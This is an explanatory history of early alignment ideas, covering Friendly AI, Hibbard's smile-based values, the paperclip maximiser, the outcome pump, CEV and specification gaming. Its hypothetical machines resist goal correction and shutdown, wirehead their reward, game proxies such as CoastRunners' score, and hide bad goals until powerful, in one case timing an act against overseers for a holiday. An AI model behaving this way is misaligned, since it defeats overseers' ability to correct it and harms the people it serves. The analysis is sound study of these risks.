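Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* at 21, as a self-taught AI theorist at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had meant it to be a short supplement to another paper, but the first draft, which he announced in April in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), was more than twice as long as the rest of that paper.

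Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, even after it has become far more intelligent than they are. He thought an AI that rewrote its own code might reach that level within weeks or hours. He was also nearly certain that its programmers would make mistakes. He therefore spent little effort on wording the AI's goal and most of it on designing an AI that would want to find and correct errors in its goal.

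### Supergoals and subgoals

A *supergoal* is a goal that the AI values for its own sake. A *subgoal* has value only because the AI predicts that it will lead to a supergoal, as a commuter opens the car door in order to drive to work. In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the only supergoal. Every other goal, including self-improvement, is a subgoal and loses its value if it stops serving Friendliness.

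His best illustration is an AI that wants to make a loud noise. It has a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor. During a thunderstorm it notices that flashes come before loud noises, and it becomes 80 per cent confident that flashes cause them. If so, a flash should bring a noise 95 per cent of the time. The noise is worth 100 to the AI, and flashing the monitor costs 1. (The figures below leave out the small chance that real lightning strikes at the right moment.)

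| Failed attempts so far | Confidence that flashes cause noise | Expected gain from another flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.80 × 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 75 |
| 1 | 17% | about 15 |
| 2 | 1% | slightly below 0 |

The AI stops flashing the monitor after two flashes produce no thunder. It needs no equivalent of pain or frustration to stop, because it valued flashing only as a predicted way to produce thunder, and each failure lowers its confidence in that prediction. Yudkowsky contrasted it with an AI in which value spreads by association. That AI would come to value flashes themselves because they had accompanied thunder, and would keep flashing the monitor even when no thunder followed.

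### When a subgoal displaces its supergoal

Yudkowsky used the term "subgoal stomp" for an AI pursuing a subgoal at the expense of its supergoal. His main example was the Riemann hypothesis case, which he told without mentioning Minsky. In his version, the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone.

He traced this to one of two design errors. In the first, the AI may have the right supergoal but fail to look far enough ahead. People rarely make this mistake with large actions. They think harder before dropping a refrigerator out of a window than before opening a bottle of Coke. An AI could do the same by estimating how many grams of matter an action will affect and using that estimate to decide how much thought to give to the consequences.

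Alternatively, the programmers may have made the proof itself the supergoal, which Yudkowsky called "sheer gibbering stupidity". They themselves want the proof only as a subgoal, for the sake of the people who will read it, and would not kill six billion people to get it. Making the proof the AI's supergoal leaves all of this out. A footnote gives the more ordinary example of a traffic controller whose supergoal is to keep traffic moving. It may run over pedestrians to increase speeds because it has never considered that this is bad.

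Yudkowsky did not expect a Riemann catastrophe to take careful programmers by surprise. He argued that an AI intelligent enough to convert the solar system would notice that this was unfriendly, and that smaller mistakes of the same kind would appear in the laboratory first. This argument works only if the AI's mistake is a failure to look ahead. If proving the Riemann hypothesis is the AI's supergoal, more intelligence makes the outcome worse. Laboratory warnings also require time, which Yudkowsky had told designers not to count on. He also described a "Nightmare Scenario" in which an early error wrecks the goal system and goes unnoticed until the AI can hide it.

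### Wireheading

*Wireheading* means obtaining a high score by altering the scoring. The name comes from experiments in which animals pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire. Yudkowsky called wireheading the oldest problem in Friendly AI. His example was H59, the heuristic in Lenat's program EURISKO that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Lenat's solution was a block of code that the program could not change. Yudkowsky thought this would work for a young AI but not for one that had to improve all of its own code.

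He attributed the error to what the goal refers to. Suppose the road machine stores the number of complaints in a memory cell. If its goal is for the cell to read zero, its best plan is to write a zero there. If the goal is instead for residents to have little to complain about, the machine will predict that writing a zero would leave them as unhappy as before, so the plan has no value.

A subgoal can't promote itself either. Suppose the machine is 90 per cent confident that filling potholes improves the roads. Changing the stored figure to 100 per cent would make it fill more potholes. But the machine evaluates this change, like any other action, by its predicted effect on the supergoal of better roads, and the change would take crews away from more useful work. Yudkowsky insisted that such an action would not even be tempting.

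EURISKO had no such check, and an AI can perform one only if it can predict the effects of changing itself. Until an AI can do this, Yudkowsky would have its programmers tell it that any change to its goal system is probably very undesirable. Neither safeguard would stop a machine whose supergoal is few complaints from disconnecting the complaints line's telephones, because it can do that without changing its own memory.

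### One mistaken instruction

Suppose the programmers want good roads but tell the road machine that serving the city well means having few complaints about potholes. Yudkowsky first considered an AI that treats such an instruction as correct by definition. If this AI has three supergoals and its programmers want to delete one, it predicts that its future self will pursue all three if it refuses and only two if it agrees, so refusing is better by its present goals. Russell's coffee-fetching robot protects its off switch for a similar reason. A road machine built this way would disconnect the complaint line and then resist anyone who tried to correct its goal.

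**Uncertain supergoals.** Yudkowsky's answer was to have the AI treat its supergoals as probably right, as it already treats its subgoals. For example, the machine might be 90 per cent confident that what matters is having few complaints and 10 per cent confident that it is having good roads. The scores come from the pothole example at the start.

| Plan | Worth if complaints matter | Worth if roads matter | Expected worth |
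|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the line | 100 | 10 | 91 |
| Resurface weak streets | 80 | 90 | 81 |
| Ask first, then choose | 100 | 90 | 99 |

Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask, as long as asking lowers the score by less than 8 points. Without asking, an uncertain machine would still disconnect the telephones, because that scores higher than resurfacing.

Yudkowsky worked out how much an answer should change the AI's mind by imagining 100,000 possible worlds. A given plan is Friendly in 90,000 of them.

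| What the programmer does | Worlds where the plan is Friendly | Worlds where it is not | AI's new confidence in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| Objects | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Says nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

A single objection is enough to convince the AI that a plan is bad, because it believes that programmers hardly ever object to a good one. But silence raises its confidence that the plan is good from 90 to about 95 per cent. Yudkowsky called this an unintended consequence. It is harmless if the programmers are paying attention. If city hall looks only at the complaint count and says nothing, the machine will treat that silence as mild approval.

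**External reference semantics.** Yudkowsky warned that merely attaching probabilities to supergoals would not be enough. If a typed "yes" raises the strength of a goal, the AI may treat the typed "yes" as what it is really after. In one of his dialogues, an AI concludes that its true goal is its programmer's satisfaction, and offers to rewire his brain so that he will be completely satisfied. He therefore wanted the AI to regard its goal as something outside itself that the programmers' words describe imperfectly. The road machine could represent its goal in three ways:

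- It could aim at whatever its record labelled "good service" contains. It could then change the record to "crews stay in the depot", which is wireheading.
- It could aim at few complaints. It would gain nothing by changing the record, but it would resist correction.
- It could aim at the good service that the programmers were trying to describe, with "few complaints" as its best description so far. It would then welcome a correction as a mapmaker welcomes a better survey, and a forged "yes" would be useless because it would contain no information about good service.

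**Shaper/anchor semantics.** The machine now asks whether it should disconnect the line. The programmer is busy and sincerely believes that only complaints matter, so he says yes. The machine's confidence rises to 99.86 per cent, because it assumes that he knows what good service is. To deal with such cases, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to study the *shapers* of a person's moral judgements, the causes behind them, such as principles, emotions and factual beliefs. *Anchors* are judgements that the programmers supply directly, for instance to tell a young AI that an act is wrong before it can work out why.

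The road machine might find that the programmer's answer came from a wish for people to travel safely and a belief that people always report bad roads. It can test the belief by surveying the streets. If people in some districts with terrible roads rarely call to report them, it can discard the belief and keep the wish. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where the Dexters and the Sinisters fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents, so an AI that understood this could use accident figures to settle the dispute.

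**Causal validity semantics.** The fault may also lie in how the programmers built the machine. Suppose a bug makes it record every reply as "yes". The programmers shout that the machine must not touch the telephones, and it records that they approve. Studying their reasons won't correct the mistake, because the machine has the wrong reply. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to trace the causes of its own design and judge which were valid. The programmers' intention that the machine should record what they say is a valid cause of its code, but a typing error is not. The machine should therefore report the bug and accept a repair, even though the faulty code is part of it.

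Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, a reply to a reader on a mailing list, illustrated this with an AI called Aileen. Her programmer explains that if her plans horrify people, her programmers have probably built her wrongly. Horror is only a clue, since selfish programmers might be horrified that their AI will not make them kings of the world. While she is young, however, she should nearly always defer to her programmers, because somebody can probably undo the harm if she agrees with them when they are mistaken, but the harm may be permanent if she overrules them when they are right.

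Aileen objects that she can memorise the rule, but if the foundations of her reasoning are wrong, they will override it and she will think she is right. The programmer replies that everything she knows about his intentions depends on him, and that if she is right, she will still be able to see the mistake after giving way. She accepts this, and deduces that programmers who contradict their own earlier advice on recognising mistakes are more likely to be wrong. This gives her a reason to doubt some corrections, although the rule was meant to make her accept them. The programmer agrees with her deduction but tells her to report such cases as probable design faults.

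An AI that is willing to accept correction may still receive it too late. In the 2001 dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it starts turning the universe into copies of him. A version with causal validity semantics agrees at once to revise its goals, but it has already transformed the Midwest during the conversation. Only the last version, which has learned that it makes mistakes and that a ten-second delay does little harm, checks with him before acting. Checking first meets Wiener's 1960 condition that criticism must come before the harm is permanent.

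### Devils, golems and Wiener

Yudkowsky thought that most worries about machines granting wishes literally came from projecting human feelings onto them. He distinguished two versions of what he called the Devil's Contract problem. In the "diabolic" version, a resentful servant deliberately picks a harmful reading of its orders. In the "golemic" version, the servant fails to see which readings its master would accept. His examples of the second version are the golems in Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*, which dig ditches ten miles long and polish dishes until they are as thin as paper.

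Yudkowsky dismissed the diabolic version, in which the AI resents its orders, as a fairy tale. He argued that such resentment is a product of human evolution and will not appear in a program by itself. He took the golemic version, in which the AI misinterprets its orders, more seriously but denied that it was inevitable. Someone who decides to cross the street does not worry that he will interpret this as paving it over. Yudkowsky concluded that programmers should stop adding clauses to the contract and give the AI whatever produces such wishes in people, so that it would form the same wishes itself.

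Wiener's literal-minded agency is a golem in this sense. His bottle factory example does not assume that the machine feels resentment, so the charge of projection does not apply to it. The two men disagreed mainly about the remedy. Wiener wanted a person in the car with a handle to take over the steering. Yudkowsky thought that programmers who set out to control an AI had already made a mistake, because a sufficiently intelligent one would evade their control. He still wanted safeguards, including a "flight recorder" that would let investigators reconstruct any past state of the AI's mind, but he expected a Friendly AI to see the need for them and help to build them.

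Yudkowsky also understated the danger when he described the golem as choosing at random among the readings that fit its orders. The road machine instead picks the plan with the highest V, as his own traffic controller does when it runs over pedestrians to raise speeds.

### Objections

*Creating Friendly AI* contains very little mathematics beyond arithmetic. Yudkowsky never defined external reference or causal validity precisely enough for anyone to prove that an AI had them, or would keep them while rewriting itself. He wrote that he thought his method of learning from failed actions was mathematically consistent but couldn't "be bothered to prove this result". He avoided formalism partly on principle, citing his own "Law of Pragmatism", under which any form of thought simple enough to formalise is too simple to contribute much to intelligence.

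The lack of precision matters most where the AI learns its supergoal. The AI can test whether flashes cause noise by flashing the monitor, but it has no comparable test for whether a plan is Friendly. Its main evidence is what the programmers say, and the programmers also told it how far to trust them. Yudkowsky admitted that this circularity was real and irreducible, but did not think it fatal. If an AI is 90 per cent confident in a plan and believes that programmers object to good and bad plans equally often, their objections will not change its confidence, however often they repeat them.

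Nobody had built any of this either. Yudkowsky relied on his own untested theory of how a self-improving AI would think, and he warned readers that the boxes in his diagrams did not stand for actual data structures. He had a fair reason to write before such an AI existed, because a design that came afterward might be too late. But without such an AI to test, no experiment could show whether a program would treat its goal as a description of something outside itself or merely use the words.

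The most serious objection is that the design relies on the AI to interpret wishes as a human would. A person who wants to cross the street does so without mishap because he formed the wish himself and interprets it with a human brain. His success shows that a mind can understand its own wishes, but not that a different kind of mind will understand them. An AI might also learn exactly what its programmers meant and still pursue what they wrote. Yudkowsky saw this and treated building an AI that *wants* to learn Friendliness as the central problem. But the programmers have to code that want while the AI still understands very little, and a mistake could affect everything it learns afterwards.

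Yudkowsky hoped that different teams following his design would end up with the same Friendly AI, whatever their own moral views. When a reader on the mailing list asked for evidence that people share enough moral psychology for this, he referred him to the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argue that complex adaptations are nearly always common to the whole species. Even if they are right, people with the same mental machinery can reach different conclusions. Two people with the same sense of fairness, for example, can disagree about whether to repair the busiest streets first or the worst ones.

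### Yudkowsky's later verdict

In that June 2002 reply, Yudkowsky was still "tentatively ready" to call the design "structurally inescapable". He wrote that anything he could imagine going wrong with it should look wrong to the AI too. He had written *Creating Friendly AI* so that somebody could continue the work if a truck ran him over, and he hoped readers would finish it knowing how to build a Friendly AI.

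Yudkowsky had changed his mind by 2004, when he put first among the technical requirements that a self-modifying goal system must preserve some precisely specified property through all its changes. He had dismissed this kind of formal demand three years earlier under his Law of Pragmatism. In autobiographical essays of 2008, he wrote about "Eliezer2001" in the third person, as someone who had been slow to admit his errors. On his website, he asked readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he did not share.

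## Smiling faces, paperclips and wishes, 2001 to 2008

In 2001, the year Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed a much simpler way to give a machine good goals. He wanted to teach the machine to recognize human happiness, then reward it for making people happy. He and Yudkowsky argued about the plan for years, often talking past each other because such a machine could go wrong in two ways.

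### Hibbard's loving machines

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Asimov's laws of robotics, arguing that laws are always ambiguous. He pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wrote that learning needs values that reinforce some behaviour and discourage the rest, as emotions do in people. He concluded that designers should choose the machine's emotions, and that the main one should be unconditional love for all humans. His plan had three steps.

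1. Fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Designers hard-wire the result into a more complex machine, which receives positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are unhappy.
3. The machine learns to predict future happiness and uses these predictions as values too, so that it can plan ahead.

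Hibbard himself saw that a machine maximising average happiness might raise the average by letting unhappy people die. If nine people score 80 and one scores 10, on an invented scale from 0 to 100, the average is 73, and it rises to 80 if the tenth person dies. Hibbard wanted the machine to resemble a mother who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. In 2006 he suggested counting the dead as maximally unhappy. In this example, the tenth person would then count as 0 after dying, and the average would fall to 72.

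### The dispute over tiny smiles

Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that a machine that valued happy faces and voices could satisfy itself with "euphoride", an imaginary happiness drug, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. The machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard answered the next day that any truly intelligent machine would build a model of the world that linked human happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He argued that a baby starts with simple values such as warmth and milk, which grow into love for its mother. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

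But the baby has a human brain, and nobody knows how much of its growth from wanting milk to feeling love depends on that. Yudkowsky's 2001 comparison with a man crossing the street had the same weakness.

In 2006, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with smiley-faces in a draft chapter he circulated for a book on global catastrophes. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people might put a tiny picture of a smiley-face in the same class, and whether a superintelligence built on it would fill the galaxy with such pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this a contradiction because it assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley-face from a human face.

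Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way someone wants. Any computer can tell two photographs apart by comparing their pixels, but nothing in a photograph marks it as a good example. The programmer supplies that information, but only for the photographs he labels.

Even for very small pictures, labelled examples can fit many different classifications. A picture made of four squares, each black or white, can look 16 different ways. There are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort those 16 pictures into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels ten of the pictures, 2⁶, or 64, of these sortings still agree with every label. Choosing one of the 64 requires a further assumption, which comes from the learning method. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, made the same calculation for pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, of which there are already 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

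He illustrated the danger with a story that he could not trace to a source and that may not be true. Researchers train a network to find camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorts another 100 photographs correctly, but the Pentagon tests it and finds it no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

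Hibbard replied that people agree broadly on what counts as a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent learner will match their judgements if rewarded for agreeing with them. By then he had also given up hard-wiring. In a 2004 design, which Hibbard quoted in the exchange, one set of processes keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, reinforced by people's agreement. Another set learns how to act, reinforced by the happiness the first set recognises. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, since the machine could manufacture tiny speakers that chirped agreement.

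Both men claimed more than they had shown. Yudkowsky was right that success on one set of photographs does not guarantee success on photographs taken in other circumstances. But the lack of a guarantee is not evidence that a learner will fail, and designers who know of the smiley-face problem can include smiley-faces among the negative examples. Hibbard was right that a capable learner could distinguish faces from drawings as people do. His appeal to consensus works less well for things nobody has seen. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose feeding tube became the subject of a long legal fight. He argued that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine what to do in her case, because no ancient Greek had to decide such a question.

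### Two failures

In Hibbard's plan, the intended purpose U is good lives, and the designers use human smiles as examples of happiness. Suppose the machine learns from those examples to value anything shaped like a smile. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Good lives | Human smiles | Smile shapes of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine helps people | 90 | 50 | 1 |
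| The machine fixes every human face in a permanent smile | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| The machine fills the galaxy with tiny smiley-faces | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The galaxy of smiley-faces results from a *learning failure*. The designers meant human smiles, but the machine generalised from their examples in a different way. Better examples or a better learning method could fix this, and Hibbard's remarks about recognition accuracy address it directly.

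The permanent smiles result from a *wrong criterion*. The machine has learned exactly what its designers tried to teach it, but human smiles are a poor measure of good lives. Recognizing smiles more accurately would not help, because the faces really are smiling. Yudkowsky also described this case in *Magical Categories*. He wrote that even if Hibbard conveyed the concept of a smile perfectly, the machine would seem to work only while it was weak and had to please its programmers to get smiles. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire faces into permanent smiles and copy them.

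Hibbard eventually conceded that his criterion was wrong, but never that a machine would fail to learn it correctly. His later versions had replaced signs of happiness with "long-term life satisfaction". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that a machine pursuing this would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem, and declared the argument about smiley-faces "moot". Yudkowsky's 2003 euphoride example had illustrated the same error, though his tiny mannequins drew more attention.

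Hibbard then proposed that a machine should judge future outcomes by the values of people as they were at an earlier time. It would gain nothing by making later people easier to please, because the earlier people would not approve. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he also wanted the machine's goals to refer to its model of the world instead of its observations. He compared this to caring about his dogs. He wants them to be well, so he avoids delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are. This argument resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 answer to wireheading. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, gave a prize to Hibbard's 2012 paper on these ideas. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), Hibbard found the paper's ideas very similar to Russell's and took the agreement as a form of vindication.

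### Bostrom's paperclips

The paperclip maximiser is the best-known example of a machine with a bad goal. It appears twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). The first time, he uses it to argue that an artificial mind need not have human motives. A superintelligence could be content to serve humanity, but it could equally have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and would then resist any attempt to change that goal.

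Later in the paper, Bostrom explained how such a machine might come about. A well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He added a subtler case, in which a superintelligence brings about something that people now judge desirable but that turns out to be a false utopia, where things essential to human flourishing are permanently lost.

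The paperclip machine would resist a new goal for the reason Yudkowsky had given in 2001, that accepting it would be a loss by the standard of its current goal. Bostrom also found this reasoning reassuring, because a superintelligence whose top goal is friendliness will not choose to become unfriendly. The outcome therefore depends on the goal the machine is first given. Bostrom still concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built a superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could help with other dangers, such as weapons made with nanotechnology.

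It is unclear who first thought of the paperclip example. On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky mentioned an intelligence devoted to making endless paperclips in a message to the Extropians mailing list. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July, and it was on his website by 5 August. But he must have written it some time before the conference, and the two men knew each other's work. Yudkowsky believes he used the example in an even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Successive versions of the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Paperclip Maximizer* credit first Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and then Yudkowsky.

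They also disagree about its meaning. Many readers take it to be about an AI that somebody told to make paperclips, which would be a case of a wrong criterion. According to the wiki's historical note, Yudkowsky has since said he meant a machine whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to people. In his account, which describes a learning failure, the paperclips were tiny molecular shapes that happened to satisfy this goal with the fewest resources.

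Bostrom's text fits either reading. He blamed a mistake in designing the goal system and never wrote that anyone had ordered paperclips. Yudkowsky gave his explanation some fifteen years later, and his 2003 message mentions the example in passing, so the message does not show what he meant at the time. Wiener's bottle factory is the better example of a machine that somebody did order to make too much of something.

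### The outcome pump

In November 2007, Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" criticised an online project whose members tried to write wishes without loopholes, including a long, lawyerly wish for immortality. In place of a genie, he imagined a device with no mind, the *outcome pump*. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so a user who asks for heads and then flips a coin sees heads.

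The user can also set different chances of a reset for different outcomes. If time resets 99 per cent of the time after heads and 1 per cent of the time after tails, the odds change from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general,

new chance of an outcome ∝ its ordinary chance × (1 − its chance of a reset).

In the story, a man in a wheelchair watches a building burn with his elderly mother inside. The pump does not understand English, so he shows it her photograph and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the middle of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body high into the air.

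To illustrate why with invented figures, suppose the pump's chance of keeping an outcome is one in a trillion if she stays at the centre, one in a billion at 20 metres and one in a thousand at 60 metres. The last column is for a different wish, in which the pump keeps any outcome that leaves her outside and almost never keeps one that leaves her inside.

| Outcome | Ordinary chance | If he wishes her as far away as possible | If he wishes her outside |
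|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 90% | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |
| A neighbour carries her out, to 20 metres | 9.99% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| An explosion throws her body 60 metres | 0.01% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The son could blame his choice of distance and try again. Yudkowsky gave him one safeguard from the start, an Emergency Regret Button. Any future in which he presses it is almost certain to be reset, so the pump should avoid outcomes that would upset him that much. But as he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him, because the pump favours futures in which nobody presses it.

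Other patches run into similar trouble. The table below carries the story further than Yudkowsky did.

| The son adds | What could still happen |
|---|---|
| She must be alive | She lands alive and never wakes up |
| She must be alive and unhurt | The neighbour who carries her out dies of his burns |
| Nobody within range of the pump's scanners may be hurt | The neighbour collapses round the corner |
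| Nobody anywhere may be hurt | The pump breaks, because somebody is always getting hurt somewhere |

The son could allow for ordinary accidents in other places, but he would then have to say which accidents are ordinary. Yudkowsky also asked whether it would be worth getting the mother out with a crushed foot, or with only her head intact, and whether it would matter if a team was waiting outside to freeze the head. People will answer differently, and few have an answer ready when they make the wish. He concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He thought this morality was finite but far too large to write out in a wish.

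The table with the neighbour suggests that this claim is too strong. The plain wish for her to be outside leads to an ordinary rescue 99.9 per cent of the time, though it leaves out nearly everything the son cares about. It works because the pump discards only the futures in which she stays inside, and an ordinary rescue is by far the most likely of those that remain. The first wish went wrong because it kept rewarding extra distance, which favoured a freak event over a rescue by the neighbour.

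But the short wish is safe only when the good outcomes that satisfy it are more likely than the bad ones. Suppose the stairs have collapsed, and the chance that a neighbour reaches her is one in a million instead of one in ten. If the chance of the explosion is still one in ten thousand, it now happens in about 99 per cent of the futures in which she gets out. People would often be in this position, because they mostly need an outcome pump for things that are unlikely to happen by themselves.

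Yudkowsky sorted genies into those too weak or stupid to be very dangerous, those for which no wish is safe, and those to whom a person can safely say, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for." That last wish is short, and it is safe because of what the genie already values. His conclusion is therefore best read as a claim about how much the wish and the genie must contain together.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

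Three years before that essay, Yudkowsky had tried to say what the third kind of genie should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he imagined a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, mistakenly thinking the diamond is in it. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, where the diamond is. Yudkowsky called this want Fred's *volition*.

Yudkowsky proposed that the first AI should work out humanity's volition by predicting what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. The AI should act where these predicted wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. In the term "coherent extrapolated volition", "extrapolated" refers to the prediction and "coherent" to the agreement. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting procedure, which could be replaced with something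 else if that is what people were predicted to want.

This answers the outcome pump problem. The son would not have asked for distance if he had known about the gas main, so the machine would not blow up the building. He does not have to list the harms he forgot, because the machine looks for what he would have said about them. In 2006 Yudkowsky applied the same idea to Hibbard's training examples, asking how a programmer would have labelled them if he had known more or thought faster. Bostrom had made a related suggestion in 2003, that people unsure how to value an outcome could ask a superintelligence how they would have judged it after very long and careful thought.

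The main difficulty is that nobody can check the machine's prediction of what people would want if they were wiser. Fred can open box B and see the diamond, but he has no similar way to check what he would want after a thousand years of thought. His present opinion cannot serve as the test, since the procedure is meant to correct it. If the machine predicts that a wiser humanity would want something that horrifies everybody alive, the prediction may be right or mistaken, and nobody could tell which. Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the result and veto it, but that person could not tell either.

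The result also depends on how the machine extrapolates. Suppose a man has no firm view on the death penalty. In one simulation he first studies wrongful executions, and in another he first meets the families of murder victims. He ends up learning the same facts in both, yet he may reach opposite opinions. The programmers have to give the machine a rule for choosing between the two versions of him or combining them. That rule is also a stated purpose, so it can differ from the intended one. A machine that acts only where both versions agree is more cautious, but it may seldom be able to act.

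Yudkowsky gave priority to the technical problem of making an AI carry out its designers' intentions. Arguing about what an AI should want, he wrote, is like planning the victory party before winning the battle, because without a technical solution those intentions will have no effect on the outcome. Even if the designers chose the right criterion, such as a perfect definition of humanity's volition, a machine could still learn it wrongly.

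### Would a clever machine not know what we meant?

Hibbard's charge of contradiction has lasted longer than his proposal. Richard Loosemore, an AI developer, took up the smiley-face dispute in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He complained that people who tell such stories have a strange definition of intelligence, under which a machine can be superintelligent while making suggestions that would seem insane coming from a person. His argument goes further than Hibbard's. He pointed out that the machine in these stories knows its reasoning is fallible and has masses of evidence that its makers never meant what it is about to do, yet acts as though its conclusion could not be wrong. Loosemore argued that a machine that ignored conflicting evidence in this way would blunder in everything else it did, and would never become powerful enough to threaten anybody.

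The psychologist Steven Pinker made a shorter version famous. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker (2019) listed the paperclips, the galaxy of smiley-faces, and a dam controller that floods a town to maintain the dam's water level. He called such stories "self-refuting" because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes in understanding. He argued that intelligence includes interpreting what a speaker intends and balancing conflicting goals.

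The usual reply accepts that the machine understands. Rob Bensinger summed it up in the title of a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He argued that a superintelligence could work out exactly what its programmers had wanted, but would act on this only if its code already made it care. By the time it could explain a mistake in that code, it might have no reason to let them correct it. Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine can know its plan is bad for people and still not count this against the plan, if its objective gives the harm no weight.

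The machine that repairs the city's roads shows how this could happen. Suppose it understands people very well and predicts that city hall would be furious to find the complaints line disconnected. Its score counts only complaints, so the prediction affects when it disconnects the line, but not whether it does. It waits until the Friday before a holiday, using its understanding of people's wishes to act against them more effectively.

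Pinker's own essay contains part of the reply. Arguing against the fear that AI will want to dominate people, he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" and that goals are separate from intelligence. If so, a machine may interpret a request correctly without wanting to carry it out as the speaker meant it. *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*, another wiki entry, quotes Yudkowsky's 2006 joke on the same point. Someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, forgetting to ask whether the superintelligence would want to bake them.

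As Pinker points out, engineers do test machines before giving them control, and he notes that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks. Testing would expose a dam controller that floods a model town. Testing is less reliable for a machine like Hibbard's, which behaves well as long as pleasing people is its best way to get smiles. To detect the problem, testers would have to give the machine the power to do something worse, or find out its goal by some means other than watching it.

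Each side's argument depends on an assumption about how people will build the machine. Loosemore and Pinker assume that the machine will use its mature knowledge of people to interpret a goal such as "make people happy", and will want to act on that interpretation. Loosemore also assumes that it will treat its goals as it treats its beliefs, revising both when evidence counts against them. That is possible, and Yudkowsky attempted it in 2001 with his uncertain supergoals, but he thought designers would have to make it happen.

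Bensinger's and Russell's arguments depend on the machine's goal being fixed separately from what it later comes to understand. This is true of a program that maximises a score its designers wrote down, which was the usual picture of AI in these debates. It is less obviously true of a machine that first learns what people mean and then receives its goals in words, as language models do. Its makers could try to define its goal using a concept it already has. They would still have to make it act on that concept. Bensinger argues that understanding alone will not make it do so, but his argument gives no reason to think the task is impossible.

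## Early predictions that present systems bear out

Hibbard, Yudkowsky and their critics argued about machines that nobody could yet test. Researchers can now run experiments on language model agents that write and run code, open files and use other tools over many steps. Developers instruct these agents in words, but they also train many of them by reinforcement learning, often with automatic checks that decide the reward. An agent may therefore have both its instructions and a learned habit of doing whatever passed the checks. If it then behaves as Wiener, Lenat or Yudkowsky described, they were right about the outcome but may have been wrong about the cause.

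### How specification gaming got its name

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, December 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for moving round the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

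Clark and Amodei blamed imperfect but easily measured proxies, which designers use because they often cannot capture exactly what they want. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the boat's circling. This is plausible, since anyone who watched for a minute would have seen that the boat was not racing.

Several people kept lists of such cases. Krakovna merged these lists into one in her blog post *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2 April 2018) and called the behaviour specification gaming. She acknowledged that the category was somewhat vague and limited it to clear hacks, leaving out solutions that are merely poor.

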